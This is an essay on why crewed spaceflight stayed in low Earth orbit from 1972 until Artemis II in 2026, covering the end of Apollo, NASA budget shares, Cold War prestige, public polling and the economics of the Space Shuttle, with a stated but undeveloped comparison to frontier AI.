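# Why crewed exploration beyond low Earth orbit stopped, and whether the reasons could apply to frontier AI

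## What stopped in 1972 and what needs explaining

Between December 1968 and December 1972, the United States sent nine Apollo crews to the Moon, six of which landed. Nobody travelled that far again until April 2026, when four astronauts flew round the Moon on Artemis II. In the 53 years between, governments and companies launched people into space hundreds of times, but every crew stayed in low Earth orbit, the region a few hundred kilometres up where the Space Shuttle flew and the International Space Station still orbits.

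The usual explanations are that the United States had already won its Cold War race, that the trip cost too much, that it earned nothing, that fatal accidents had made NASA (the American space agency) cautious, and that the money went to the Shuttle and the space station. Some argue instead that Apollo itself was unusual and that its end needs no special explanation. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors) is also expensive and competitive, which raises the question of whether similar reasons could stop it too while its builders still had the means to continue.

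### The distance

The space station flies about 400 kilometres up. The Moon is on average about 384,000 kilometres away, nearly a thousand times as far. If Earth were a globe 30 centimetres across, the station would be about a centimetre above the surface and the Moon about nine metres away. Engineers usually put the upper edge of low Earth orbit at 2,000 kilometres. The highest crewed flight of the gap, the private Polaris Dawn mission of 2024, reached about 1,400 kilometres.

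The difference in effort is smaller than the distances suggest, though. A craft in low orbit already moves at nearly 8 kilometres per second, and roughly another 3 will send it to the Moon. But a rocket first has to lift the propellant for that extra speed, along with whatever the crew needs to slow down, land and come home. The Saturn V, the expendable heavy rocket used for the Apollo lunar missions, could do this, but the Shuttle, a partly reusable vehicle that flew from 1981 to 2011, could not.

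### The order of decisions, 1966 to 1972

The United States took about six years to stop sending crews beyond low Earth orbit, and the process began before anyone had reached the Moon. NASA's spending peaked in 1966, when engineers were still building and testing the Apollo hardware. Over the next two years, President Lyndon Johnson declined to approve any of the agency's proposals for what should follow Apollo. In *Lessons from the Past*, the space historian John Logsdon (2014) writes that Johnson was deferring the choice to his successor and made no specific decision to lower the programme's priority.

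Accounts differ on when Saturn V production ended, because there were two decisions. In August 1968 James Webb, then NASA's administrator, stopped the purchase of long-lead parts (those that take longest to make and must be ordered first) for a sixteenth and a seventeenth rocket, limiting production to the fifteen already under contract. Planners still hoped in 1969 to order more, but in January 1970 Webb's successor, Thomas Paine, announced that NASA would suspend production indefinitely after the fifteenth rocket. Logsdon treats the suspension as a consequence of President Richard Nixon's refusal to back further exploration. That fits the 1970 announcement, but Webb had set the limit of fifteen before Nixon's election, and four months before a crew first flew on a Saturn V.

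Nixon took office in January 1969, and Apollo 11 landed on 20 July. On 4 August, NASA presented a plan for Mars to the Space Task Group, the committee Nixon had asked to recommend what should follow Apollo. Under the plan, a crew would leave Earth on 12 November 1981 and arrive at Mars on 9 August 1982. The White House rejected the plan within six months.

NASA had meant to attempt ten landings, on Apollo 11 through Apollo 20. It gave up three of them in 1970:

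- On 4 January it cancelled Apollo 20, so that the rocket could launch Skylab, a space station in low Earth orbit.
- On 2 September, after more budget cuts, it cancelled two further missions and renumbered the rest, so that the series would now end with Apollo 17.

People usually call the cancelled flights Apollo 18, 19 and 20, but one of the two that NASA dropped in September 1970 was the mission until then called Apollo 15, a simpler flight than those that followed. Logsdon counts two cancellations in 1970, leaving out Apollo 20. NASA cancelled three landings in all and lost a fourth when an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in April 1970, so six of the ten planned landings took place.

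On 7 March 1970, between the two rounds of cancellation, Nixon issued a statement saying that space spending must take its place "within a rigorous system of national priorities". Under what Logsdon calls the Nixon space doctrine, space would compete for money like any other government activity, without the special priority it had under Apollo. By the summer of 1971 Nixon wanted to cancel Apollo 16 and 17 as well. Caspar Weinberger, deputy director of the White House budget office, talked him out of it.

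On 5 January 1972 Nixon announced that he had approved the Space Shuttle. Apollo 16 flew that April and Apollo 17 in December. As the last crew lifted off from the Moon on 14 December, Nixon said in a statement that people might not walk there again in that century. Two complete Saturn Vs remained, and both became museum exhibits.

### NASA's share of the budget

Two common measures of the priority the government gave to space are NASA's share of all federal spending and its share of non-defence discretionary spending, which is what Congress sets each year for everything except the military. Most federal spending is mandatory, meaning that existing law requires it, as with Social Security pensions, and it has grown greatly since the 1960s. NASA's money comes from the smaller, non-defence discretionary part, as The Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, explains. Logsdon prefers the second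 measure for that reason.

| Fiscal year | Share of all federal spending | Share of non-defence discretionary spending | NASA's budget in 2025 dollars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1966 | 4.4% | 19% | $65 billion |
| 1969 | 2.3% | about 12% (Logsdon: just above 8%) | $43 billion |
| 1973 | 1.35% | about 6% | $29 billion |
| 2025 | 0.35% | about 2.5% | $25 billion |

The U.S. Government Printing Office's *Outlays by Budget Enforcement Act Category* puts federal non-defence discretionary spending in 1966 at $31.1 billion. NASA spent about $5.9 billion that year, or 19% of that total.

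Logsdon's figure for 1969 looks too low. He took his shares from a table in the National Research Council's *NASA's Strategic Direction and the Need for a National Consensus* (2012). The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Outlays for Discretionary Programs* lists $82.7 billion for defence in 1969, out of a discretionary total of roughly $117 billion. NASA spent about $4.2 billion, or 12% of the roughly $35 billion left for non-defence programmes.

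The difference affects whether Johnson or Nixon made the larger cuts. Logsdon writes that Johnson reduced NASA's share by a bigger percentage than any president after him. If the share stood at 12% when Nixon took office, it fell by a little over a third between 1966 and 1969 and by half between 1969 and 1973, so the claim doesn't hold on Logsdon's preferred measure. It does hold for NASA's total spending, which fell by about $1.7 billion in the first three years and only $0.9 billion in the next four, and for its share of all federal spending, which also fell more before 1969. Much of the fall in the discretionary share under Nixon came from growth elsewhere, as non-defence discretionary spending rose from about $35 billion to more than $50 billion while NASA's part of it shrank.

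The present-day figure of 2.5% is rougher because it divides NASA's $24.9 billion for 2025 by the $986 billion of non-defence discretionary spending that the Tax Policy Center's *Outlays by Budget Enforcement Act Category* projects for 2029. It still continues the decline Logsdon describes, from between 4 and 6% in 1977 to 2002 to between 3 and 4% in the following decade or so.

NASA's budget has fallen less in purchasing power, shown in the last column of the table, than as a share of federal spending. Its share is less than a tenth of what it was in 1966, but it still has well over a third of the purchasing power it had that year and most of what it had in 1973. Nearly all the fall in purchasing power had happened by the mid-1970s, and the share kept falling afterwards mainly because the rest of the government grew. NASA flew Artemis II in a year when its budget, adjusted for inflation,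 was smaller than in the year of Apollo 17.

### Where Artemis stands

Artemis is NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. Its crews fly in the Orion capsule, launched by the Space Launch System (SLS), a heavy rocket derived largely from Shuttle hardware. Artemis II was the programme's first crewed flight. Reid Wiseman, Victor Glover, Christina Koch and the Canadian Jeremy Hansen launched on 1 April 2026 and flew around the far side of the Moon on 6 April. *Artemis II kicks off trip around the moon*, by Marcia Dunn (2026) for the Associated Press, gave their planned closest approach as about 6,550 kilometres. They broke the Apollo 13 crew's 1970 record for distance from Earth, 400,171 kilometres.

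They followed a free-return trajectory, the same kind of path as Apollo 13, on which the Moon's and Earth's gravity bends the craft's course back towards Earth with little need for fuel. They did not land on the Moon or orbit it, though Apollo 8 had orbited it in 1968. The flight took ten days.

The next mission, Artemis III, will not leave low Earth orbit. NASA had intended it to be the Moon landing, but in late February 2026 changed it to a test near Earth. Under the plan in NASA's (2026) October update, Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin will first launch a test version of its Blue Moon lander, and four astronauts will follow in Orion and dock with it. Elon Musk's SpaceX will then launch a test version of its Starship lander, and Orion will leave Blue Moon and dock with that. NASA plans to fly the mission in 2027 and keep the crew in orbit for 14 days. The landing has moved to Artemis IV, in 2028.

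These dates may slip. *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (Aerospace America, 2026) cited officials who considered the mission on track for mid-2027, but *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight* (Wall, 2026), published the same day, noted that the agency had given no firm launch date. A month earlier, NASA administrator Jared Isaacman had told staff in an email that Artemis III was about three months late and that summer 2027 was the best case, according to *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028* (Sauers, 2026). NASA also hasn't picked a lander for 2028 and will wait for testing to show which of the two is the obvious choice, according to *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (CBS News, 2026).

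Isaacman seems fairly relaxed about that. In an interview covered in Infobae's *El jefe de la NASA detalló la nueva estrategia* (2026), he said that, for the moment, having the landers ready mattered less than launching a big rocket at least once a year. NASA's *Artemis III Astronaut Andre Douglas Visits VAB* (2026), a notice about a crew member's visit on 17 November, gave the same plan as before. The return to deep space therefore consists of one flight so far, and the next crew will go beyond low Earth orbit in 2028 at the earliest.

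### Three questions

Someone who asks why people stopped going to the Moon may be asking any of these:

- Why did Apollo end?
- Why did nothing replace it for 53 years?
- Why have the flights resumed?

Logsdon distinguishes the end of the Moon landings from the long absence that followed. Nixon could have ended the landings and still named a later destination, or approved the Shuttle as the first step towards one, but he did neither. Logsdon therefore treats the failure to set a new goal, and the approval of a Shuttle with no long-term plan for its use, as separate decisions whose consequences lasted for decades after the final Apollo flight. The absence also depended on later presidents, most of whom, on Logsdon's account, accepted the essentials of the 1970 doctrine. George H. W. Bush in 1989 and George W. Bush in 2004 proposed returning to the Moon, but neither programme got a crew there.

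A cause that answers one of these questions well may not answer another at all. For example, Nixon approved the Shuttle sixteen months after NASA cancelled the last of the lost landings, so the approval cannot have caused the cancellations. The hope of a Shuttle may have contributed, since NASA gave up the two missions of September 1970 partly to keep money free for future projects. The Shuttle is a much stronger candidate for the years from 1981 to 2011, when NASA was paying to fly it. But after it retired, almost fifteen more years passed before Artemis II.

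Going to the Moon was expensive both in 1961, when President John F. Kennedy committed the country to doing it, and in 1972, when the missions stopped. Something that stays the same can help explain why a situation persists, but it can't explain by itself why the situation changed. Cost therefore has to combine with something that did change, such as how much the government was willing to pay.

Whatever ended Apollo must already have been present between 1966 and 1970, when Johnson and Nixon turned down proposed successors, Webb and Paine closed the rocket production line, and NASA cancelled some of the planned landings. A full explanation of the gap that followed has to cover all five decades, whether with one cause or several in succession. The return in April 2026 must be explained by something that changed much earlier, because NASA was already developing Orion in the 2000s and Congress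 ordered the SLS in 2010. An explanation that doesn't account for the return may still be right about why Apollo ended.

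## The view that the Cold War motive had been satisfied

The United States won the race with the Soviet Union in July 1969, which is an obvious candidate for what changed between 1966 and 1972. On this view, the government had funded Apollo to win that race and saw no reason to keep funding it afterward.

Three historians of the space programme hold versions of this view. Neufeld (2023), in *Back to the Moon ... to stay?*, considers it "foreordained", in hindsight, that Apollo would not last. Kennedy had set out to beat the Soviet Union to a landing, or at least to compete with it, and winning made it harder to argue for continuing. Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, argues that Kennedy would never have committed to going to the Moon without a Cold War crisis, and that space enthusiasts are wrong to treat his decision as the normal way to make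 space policy. Logsdon focuses on Nixon, who he argues saw little to gain, at home or abroad, from more landings or a Mars programme.

All three accounts depend on the point that a government trying to impress other countries can be first to the Moon only once. A second landing shows that the first wasn't luck, but it's hard to say what a sixth or seventh adds. Each landing still costs about the same, which Neufeld puts at over $400 million, or several billion in today's money. The crew also remains in danger, and a fatal accident would lose the country some of the admiration it had already earned. A president who cared only about prestige would therefore stop at some point after the first success, even with rockets left over.

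The scientific return, by contrast, was growing. Neufeld notes that the expeditions after Apollo 11 shifted decisively towards science and brought back samples and data from several regions of the Moon. The government stopped just as it was getting more science for its money, which is easier to explain if the main purpose was to beat the Soviet Union than if it was science.

### Kennedy's reasons

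Kennedy announced the goal on 25 May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. In his *Special Message to the Congress on Urgent National Needs* (1961) he presented it as part of a battle "between freedom and tyranny". He told Congress that space mattered because of its effect on "the minds of men everywhere" who were still deciding which road to take, so the audience he had in mind was largely abroad.

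Kennedy's behaviour before Gagarin's flight fits this. Early in 1961, NASA asked him for extra money. According to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*, he approved some for a larger rocket, where the United States seemed to be behind, but no significant addition for Apollo. Apollo was then a plan to fly around the Moon without landing.

Kennedy was blunter in private. On 21 November 1962 he met James Webb and other officials at the White House to discuss whether to ask Congress for about $400 million more, which might bring the landing forward by up to six months. Kennedy recorded the conversation, and Dwayne Day later prepared the *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*.

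Kennedy asked Webb whether the landing was NASA's top priority. Webb said it was one of the top priorities. Kennedy disagreed. He said the landing mattered for "international political reasons", that it was "in a sense a race", and that reaching the Moon second would be "like being second any time". He said weather satellites, communications and general space science could wait six or nine months. He would not rush to spend six or seven billion dollars just to find out about space, and would spread that work over five or ten years. He wanted to go faster because of the implications for defence and because the Soviet Union had made space "a test of the system".

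Kennedy then said, "I'm not that interested in space," the remark people now quote most often. He was pressing Webb to give the landing more priority than Webb wanted to, so the remark doesn't mean he didn't care about Apollo. Space apart from the race didn't interest him much. The only justification he could see for spending that was wrecking the budget was the hope of overtaking the Soviet Union after starting a couple of years behind.

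Webb had a different aim, which he called "preeminence in space". In a letter to Kennedy nine days later, which NASA has published, he wrote that the national objective was to become pre-eminent in all the important parts of space activity. This aim could have supported a much longer programme, because a country has to keep working to stay ahead.

But Kennedy had already explained why he wouldn't pay for it. He complained that the United States had been telling everyone for five years that it was pre-eminent in space, and nobody believed it because the Soviet Union had the big booster. A landing would be dramatic evidence that anyone could understand, which made it worth billions to him but also meant the job would be finished once somebody had landed.

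Kennedy was willing to share the landing. At Vienna in June 1961, about ten days after his speech, he suggested to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that they make it a joint mission, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. Kennedy proposed it again at the United Nations in September 1963. The same month he told Webb that the country needed to find a military use for what it was spending in space, because otherwise "it does look like a stunt", according to the JFK Library (2011). So even Kennedy doubted, nearly six years before the first landing, that the race alone could justify the money.

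### From top priority to ordinary business

Nixon called the week of the Apollo 11 flight the greatest "since the Creation", and in November 1969 he sat through a rainstorm to watch Apollo 12 lift off, becoming the first sitting president to attend a crewed launch. Logsdon (2014), in *When Nixon Stopped Human Exploration*, tells both stories to show how quickly his enthusiasm faded. By December Nixon was saying privately that another six trips to the Moon seemed unnecessary to him, though NASA still had eight landings scheduled. *Earthrise*, the photograph of the Earth that an Apollo 8 astronaut had taken near the Moon, hung in the Oval Office that month, but by the following September a landscape painting had replaced it.

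NASA's budget plans fit the view that the Moon landing had satisfied the Cold War motive. The White House budget office had told NASA to plan for $3.5 billion in fiscal 1971, $350 million less than the year before, because it assumed that a successful landing would allow some reduction. *How Richard Nixon Changed NASA* (Callahan, 2014), a summary of a talk by Logsdon, reports that Nixon's proposed budget cut the agency by 10%. Logsdon also quotes two of Nixon's staff. Peter Flanigan remarked at the time on a feeling in the White House that the country had "had enough excitement" for now, and Clay Thomas Whitehead said that neither NASA nor anyone else ever gave the White House a compelling reason to push the space program.

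*After Apollo*, a Space Review article about Logsdon's book on the period, reports that Nixon told an adviser in 1971 that he supported the programme because it was exploring the unknown, but added, "I don't give a damn about space." Kennedy had told Webb something similar nine years earlier. Neither man cared much for space as such, yet Kennedy began the race to the Moon and Nixon let the programme run down, which suggests that their circumstances mattered more than their interest in space. This compares only two presidents, though, and the race was not the only thing that had changed, since Nixon had also inherited the Vietnam War.

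Nixon's *Statement About the Future of the United States Space Program* (1970) sets out the policy that Logsdon calls the Nixon space doctrine. The policy does not rule out any destination, and exploration is the first of its three general purposes. The first of its six specific objectives is to continue exploring the Moon, and under the second, Nixon promised that the United States would "eventually send men to explore the planet Mars".

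The statement set no date and committed no money for Mars. It left lunar voyages after Apollo to a later decision, based on the results of the remaining flights, and confirmed that NASA's budget would fall. Nixon wrote that space activity was to be a continuing process, not a series of "separate leaps" made "on a crash timetable". In April 1962, Kennedy had given Apollo the government's highest priority rating, which NASA explains put it first in line for attention and materials. From 1970, the space programme had to compete each year with the government's other priorities.

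That was enough to end exploration, although it takes a few steps to see why.

A programme of lunar or Mars flights needs a large increase in money years before it produces results, and ordinary budgeting rarely provides one. Neufeld explains that White House budget officials and the congressional committees that allocate money tend to assume an agency's existing budget is roughly its fair share, and that it usually takes a sense of national crisis to change it drastically. For NASA this has happened once, in the 1960s. Without such an increase, an agency can still fly whatever fits within its steady budget, but it can't send people to the Moon, even if nobody votes against going.

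NASA was also badly placed in the yearly competition for funds. In *Future of NASA* (1971), a memorandum to Nixon, Caspar Weinberger pointed out that the agency's whole budget fell within the 28% of federal spending that the government could control. He wrote that officials looking for savings turned to NASA because it was "cuttable", not because it was doing a bad job or an unnecessary one. Nixon also had a political worry, and told the staff drafting the March 1970 statement that he didn't want to seem to be taking money from social programmes to pay for spectacular space projects.

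With NASA's total budget fixed, the agency's own leaders did much of the cutting. Callahan reports Logsdon's point that Thomas Paine agreed to give up the Saturn V to fund a shuttle and a space station, and that NASA itself chose to cancel two of the landings to free money for the Shuttle. Logsdon's book describes the retreat from the Moon as a decision with "several parents". The decision became harder to reverse over time, because a later president who wanted to go back would have had to pay again for factories and teams that NASA had let go.

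As evidence that the doctrine lasted, Logsdon cites what happened when people asked for an exception. In 1990 a review led by Norman Augustine, an aerospace executive, recommended that NASA's budget grow by about 10% a year in real terms, to around $30 billion in 2000, which Logsdon converts to almost $40 billion in that year's prices. The actual budget in 2000 was $13.6 billion. A 2009 review, also led by Augustine, concluded that meaningful exploration would need up to $3 billion a year more than NASA was getting.

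Although it is called a doctrine, Nixon's statement did not legally bind later presidents, and any of them could have asked Congress to treat space as special again. It described what would happen to NASA without a strong reason to do otherwise. Logsdon himself allows that Nixon may have read the public's preferences correctly, and that there may have been no good reason of national interest to override them.

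### What the public had wanted

Launius collected the polls and found that Americans had never been very keen on Apollo, although many people assume that they loved it and then lost interest. Through the 1960s, between 45 and 60% thought that the government was spending too much on space. When pollsters asked whether Apollo was worth the cost, more than half said yes only once, at the time of the Apollo 11 landing, when 53% did.

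Two other reviews of the polls, an analysis in the magazine *The New Atlantis* and the National Research Council's *Public and Stakeholder Attitudes* (2014), give much the same picture. The figures below for 1964 and 1970 come from *The New Atlantis*, those for 1961 and 1967 from the National Research Council, and the remaining two from Launius.

| Date | What pollsters asked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
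| May 1961 | Would you spend $40 billion to send a man to the Moon? | About a third willing |
| 1964 | Should the country "go all out" to beat the Russians there? | 26% yes; 66% "not too important" |
| October 1965 | Should the government pay to send astronauts to the Moon? | More than half in favour |
| July 1967 | Is it worth $4 billion a year? | About a third said yes |
| July 1969 | Is Apollo worth its cost? | 53% yes |
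| April 1970 | Was the landing worth $4 billion a year for nine years? | 39% yes; 56% no |

Public support seems to have risen briefly around the landing and then returned to normal, rather than collapsed. Neufeld writes that it "plummeted" soon after the landing, and it did fall if the July 1969 and April 1970 results are comparable. But the 39% recorded in 1970 was slightly higher than the roughly one third who thought the Moon was worth $4 billion a year in 1967. In 1973, 59% thought the government was spending too much on space, which was near the top of the 1960s range but still within it.

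These numbers depend heavily on the wording of the questions. Most of the polls mentioned the price, and The New Atlantis points out that in May 1961 the programme was about twice as popular when Gallup left the price out. Launius also warns about wording, but one of his own summaries is hard to follow. He writes that about 80% of the public has favoured the status quo in space funding since 1965, but also that in the summer of 1965 a third wanted cuts and 16% wanted an increase, which leaves at most about half for the status quo. The broad finding is safer because all three reviews reach it, though they draw on many of the same polls, and because space usually came near the bottom when pollsters made people choose between it and other programmes.

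Public opinion hardly changed, so it can't explain why the landings stopped, but presidents responded to it differently. Kennedy thought he had a reason to override it. Logsdon writes that he paid little attention to polls in 1961 showing that most people opposed spending the sums required. In January 1970 Nixon told Paine that the polls, and the people he talked to, showed a mood for cuts in space. He could have cited much the same polls at almost any time in the previous nine years.

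The polls count against a popular version of the Cold War story, in which the whole country was desperate to beat the Russians. In a 1965 poll, only 4% of people included reaching the Moon before Russia among their top three priorities for the government. The New Atlantis also compared answers to two questions from the same Harris surveys, one of which asked people to imagine that the Russians were not in space. The rivalry seemed to add only slightly to support, but this is a rough estimate because the questions also differed in other ways.

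This does little to weaken the view of Launius, Logsdon and Neufeld that the race mattered to presidents, who mostly hoped to impress people overseas. But it does mean that Apollo depended on a small number of politicians who thought the race was important, while the public went along. When those politicians left office or changed their minds, there was no large group of voters to insist on going to the Moon.

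### Why spending fell before the landing

The cuts to NASA's budget began before the Moon landing, which makes it harder to argue that victory caused them. The agency's spending peaked in 1966, three years before Apollo 11, and fell by more in those three years than in the next four. Congress began cutting the budget in 1967, when nobody yet knew who would reach the Moon first.

One reason for the decline is that development projects normally need fewer people once engineers have designed the vehicles and built the factories, test stands and launch pads, all of which has to happen before the first flight. Planners expected this from early on. In November 1962 the budget director, David Bell, gave Kennedy four possible schedules for the landing, in a memorandum that NASA's *Supporting Documents* (2002) lists among the papers for that month's meeting. On all four, new money for the lunar programme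 peaked in fiscal 1964 and fell every year afterwards. On the schedule that aimed for late 1967 without extra funds, it fell from $4.6 billion in 1964 to $1.8 billion in 1967.

Brainerd Holmes, who ran NASA's human spaceflight programme, didn't expect so steep a fall, but he wasn't forecasting growth either. He told the meeting that the landing would need between $3.5 billion and $4 billion in each of the following years. The actual peak came later than Bell had projected, and so did the landing.

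This explains why Apollo's needs fell, but not why NASA's budget as a whole did. If NASA had had a new project to begin, it could have moved its engineers and contractors onto it as Apollo wound down. NASA had proposals ready, but Johnson approved none of them between 1966 and 1968. The race was still going on then, so its end can't have been his reason.

The argument still holds if it drops the claim that winning the race was decisive. The race gave the government a reason to finish Apollo, but it had never been a reason to start anything else. Kennedy told Webb in 1962 that whatever was essential to the landing was justified and that the rest was secondary. A government that thought this way would keep paying for Apollo but turn down its successors even before the race was decided, which is roughly what Johnson did.

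A government that was merely short of money might also have finished Apollo, which was nearly complete, and postponed new projects, since that is a sensible way to save money whatever the project is for. Launius quotes *Newsweek* blaming the programme's decline on the Vietnam War and on the desperate conditions of the poor and the cities, which made spaceflight look self-indulgent. So the decisions of 1966 to 1968 don't show whether the race or the budget mattered more. Nixon's first year provides better evidence for the race, because he celebrated the landing and lost interest in repeating it within months.

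### Prestige after the race

If prestige had no longer mattered after July 1969, Nixon could have stopped flying astronauts altogether. By the summer of 1971, his officials were close to proposing that. Their tentative plans would have cancelled the last two Apollo flights and either cancelled or sharply reduced Skylab and the Shuttle.

Weinberger, whose own office drew up budgets, told Nixon on 12 August that cancelling the last two Apollo flights would be a mistake. Some of his reasons were practical: NASA's scientists and technicians would have trouble finding other work, and the teams would be very difficult to reassemble if the government changed its mind. But he considered the effect on morale and reputation most important. The Apollo flights lifted Americans' spirits, he wrote, and showed the rest of the world American superiority. Cancelling the last two just after the success of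 Apollo 15 would confirm a belief, which he feared was spreading at home and abroad, that "our best years are behind us" and that the country was "voluntarily starting to give up our super-power status".

He offered to find savings elsewhere so that NASA could have $3.3 to 3.4 billion a year, about $400 to 500 million more than the planning targets. A White House note of 13 September records that Nixon agreed, and Apollo 16 and 17 flew.

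Kennedy wanted credit for overtaking a rival, which the United States could earn only once. Weinberger's concern was that the country would look as if it was in decline, and stopping could give that impression in any year, even after a victory. But this concern justified less spending. Even before allowing for inflation, the budget he proposed was a little over half of what NASA had spent in 1966.

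The prestige argument also didn't depend on the Moon. If Nixon canceled Apollo 16 and 17, Weinberger wanted him to announce at the same time that he would fund the Shuttle, a nuclear rocket engine called NERVA, or some other major project, any of which would show that the country was still active in space. The rockets for the two flights were among the fifteen that NASA had ordered years before, so keeping the flights did not mean buying more. In 1971, then, prestige was a good enough reason to use the existing Saturn Vs, but nobody in the White House was using it to argue for new ones.

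Prestige therefore explains the loss of urgency better than it explains the retreat to low Earth orbit. Once the United States had won, it no longer needed to go to the Moon to impress anyone. But if a lunar flight had cost the same as an orbital one, Nixon would have had little reason to prefer orbit. Neufeld thinks that flying astronauts still signals great-power status, but to explain why Artemis should last, he also cites the jobs that depend on the programme and competition from China.

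Astronauts stayed near Earth in the 1970s because a president who wanted to keep them flying could do so there for less money and without promising to go anywhere farther. George Low, NASA's acting administrator, recognized this advantage in October 1970, when he suggested that a shuttle would let the United States keep flying people in space "without a commitment to a major new manned mission goal".

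## The view that getting there cost too much

Low orbit appealed to Nixon's officials partly because it was cheap, and many people think the cost of going farther explains the whole gap. On this view, the Moon was too expensive, and people could return only once it became cheaper. But "cost" can mean three very different sums, and the view is more convincing for some than for others.

### What each cost covers

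The largest cost is that of the whole programme, including everything engineers must design and build before anyone can fly. Casey Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, puts Apollo at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to the first landing. In its most expensive year it cost about $42 billion, more than one and a half times NASA's 2025 budget.

Once the rockets, spacecraft, launch pads and trained teams exist, one more landing costs far less. Neufeld's figure of over $400 million at the time seems about right. Dreier went through NASA's old budget documents for *A new accounting for Apollo* and found that the agency committed $775 million to Apollo in fiscal 1972, the year of Apollo 15 and 16, or about $390 million a landing. That figure leaves out most of the hardware, which NASA had paid for in earlier years. It also depends on how often crews flew. In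 fiscal 1971, when only Apollo 14 went to the Moon, the bill was $1.1 billion.

When people say that space has become cheaper, they usually mean launch cost, the price of putting a kilogram into low Earth orbit. That price doesn't include the cost of the spacecraft, the lander or the people who operate them.

By the end of June 1969, about two weeks before Apollo 11 lifted off, NASA had committed $21.8 billion of the $25.8 billion it would eventually spend on Apollo. Cancelling three landings the following year couldn't recover any of that money. It could save only the much smaller cost of the landings themselves, so the programme's huge total cost is a poor reason for the cancellations.

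Another landing in 1970 would have cost a few hundred million dollars, but the price stayed that low only while NASA had rockets left or could build more. By 1980 NASA had let the factories and teams go, so another landing would have required a new programme to build a heavy rocket, capsule and lander. By Dreier's count, in 2019 dollars, Apollo's launch vehicles had cost $99 billion and the lunar module about $23 billion. A new programme would not have had to repeat all of that spending, because NASA kept the launch pads and converted them for the Shuttle.

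The programme's cost therefore better explains why no crew went beyond low Earth orbit in the decades after 1972 than why Apollo ended. The decisions that ended Apollo also helped make cost an obstacle again.

### The Shuttle as the cure

NASA hoped to make all of this cheaper with a reusable vehicle. *The Space Shuttle Decision* (Heppenheimer, 1999) describes the politics and engineering behind the choice, and a chapter republished by the National Space Society includes some of the optimistic forecasts. In May 1969 the engineer Francis Clauser predicted that within a decade the average citizen would be able to afford a trip to the Moon. The next year Max Hunter, of the aircraft company Lockheed, proposed that a fully reusable shuttle flying 95 times a year would cost about $350,000 a flight.

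The White House budget office wanted better evidence than that, so NASA hired Mathematica, a consulting firm in Princeton. Its chairman, Oskar Morgenstern, a founder of game theory, directed the study with the economist Klaus Heiss. They delivered their first results in May 1971, then restated and updated them the following January in *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System* (Heiss and Morgenstern, 1972).

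They took a list of the missions that NASA and the military might fly in the 1980s and estimated the cost of flying them with throwaway rockets and with a shuttle. The difference was the saving. Since most of it would come years after the spending, they discounted it at 10% a year, counting a dollar saved later as worth less than a dollar spent now. The Shuttle was worth building if its estimated development cost was less than the discounted saving.

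The May 1971 version of the list required 736 Shuttle flights between 1978 and 1990, about 57 a year. Heiss and Morgenstern assumed a fully reusable vehicle that would cost $12.8 billion to develop and $4.6 million per flight. At a 10% discount rate, the vehicle would pay for itself after roughly 500 flights.

The government was unwilling to spend that much up front. That same month, the budget office proposed capping NASA's budget at $3.2 billion a year, and George Low responded with a plan that kept Shuttle spending below $1 billion a year. According to Heppenheimer, this was enough for the orbiter, the winged part that carries the crew, but not for a reusable booster to launch it. NASA turned to designs with a throwaway fuel tank and simpler boosters, which were cheaper to develop but more expensive to fly.

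In the January 1972 update, Heiss and Morgenstern estimated that these cheaper designs would cost about $7.5 billion to develop, including a "space tug" for reaching higher orbits and a second launch site. They also cut the number of flights between 1979 and 1990 to 624, or 514 without some of the military missions. Their tables give $4.8 billion in launch costs for the 514 flights, or about $9.3 million each. They calculated that the Shuttle would break even at 25 to 30 flights a year. That seemed safe to them because American launches in the late 1960s had been equivalent to about 61 Shuttle flights a year.

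The expected net saving of about $7.3 billion came entirely from satellites. Compared with existing rockets, the 514-flight programme would save $5.8 billion on launches but cost $5.8 billion more in vehicle development and investment, so the two cancelled out even before discounting. Heiss and Morgenstern expected astronauts to bring satellites home for repair and reuse, so the government could buy fewer new ones. In practice the Shuttle brought back only a handful, and NASA never built the tug that would have fetched satellites from higher orbits.

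In 1973 the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, was not certain that the Shuttle would save money. Its report, *Analysis Of Cost Estimates For The Space Shuttle And Two Alternate Programs*, examined NASA's claim that the Shuttle would save $5.2 billion over 581 flights. During the review, NASA gave the auditors a new list of 779 flights, with a projected saving of $16 billion. The GAO concluded that the choice between systems depended more on the assumed missions than on the hardware, and that fewer launches would make each launch more expensive. Using slightly adjusted estimates for the 581 flights, it put the discounted costs up to 1990 at $14.4 billion for the Shuttle, $14.2 billion for existing rockets and $13.4 billion for a new family of throwaway rockets.

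NASA told the auditors that economics had never been its first justification for the Shuttle, but it kept promising low prices. *More, Better, Cheaper*, a chapter of a NASA book about the Shuttle, says the Shuttle was supposed to launch satellites for between one third and two thirds of the cost of existing rockets, a projection that assumed more than fifty flights a year.

### Four or five flights a year

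The Shuttle flew 135 times in 30 years, or about 4.5 times a year, with a peak of nine flights in 1985. Including development, each flight cost an average of about $1.5 billion in 2008 dollars. That was more than eleven times the 1972 estimate, which comes to about $130 million a flight in 2008 dollars with development included.

On a rough comparison, the Shuttle's yearly cost seems to have been close to the plan, but NASA got only a tenth of the expected flights. The economists Heiss and Morgenstern expected launches to cost $495 million a year in the late 1980s, or about $2.7 billion in 2008 dollars. By 2008 NASA was spending roughly $3 billion a year on the Shuttle.

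Most of the cost of operating the Shuttle was fixed. NASA had to keep thousands of skilled workers, the launch pads and the orbiters ready whether the Shuttle flew twice a year or ten times. If *F* is this yearly cost, *n* is the number of flights that year and *v* is what each extra flight adds, the cost per flight is *F/n* + *v*. Suppose *F* is $3 billion. Each flight's share is $60 million at fifty flights a year, but $750 million at four. Each flight also needed a new fuel tank and other supplies, so *v* was not small, but the large difference in cost per flight comes from *n*. NASA still had to pay most of *F* in the years after an accident, when the Shuttle didn't fly.

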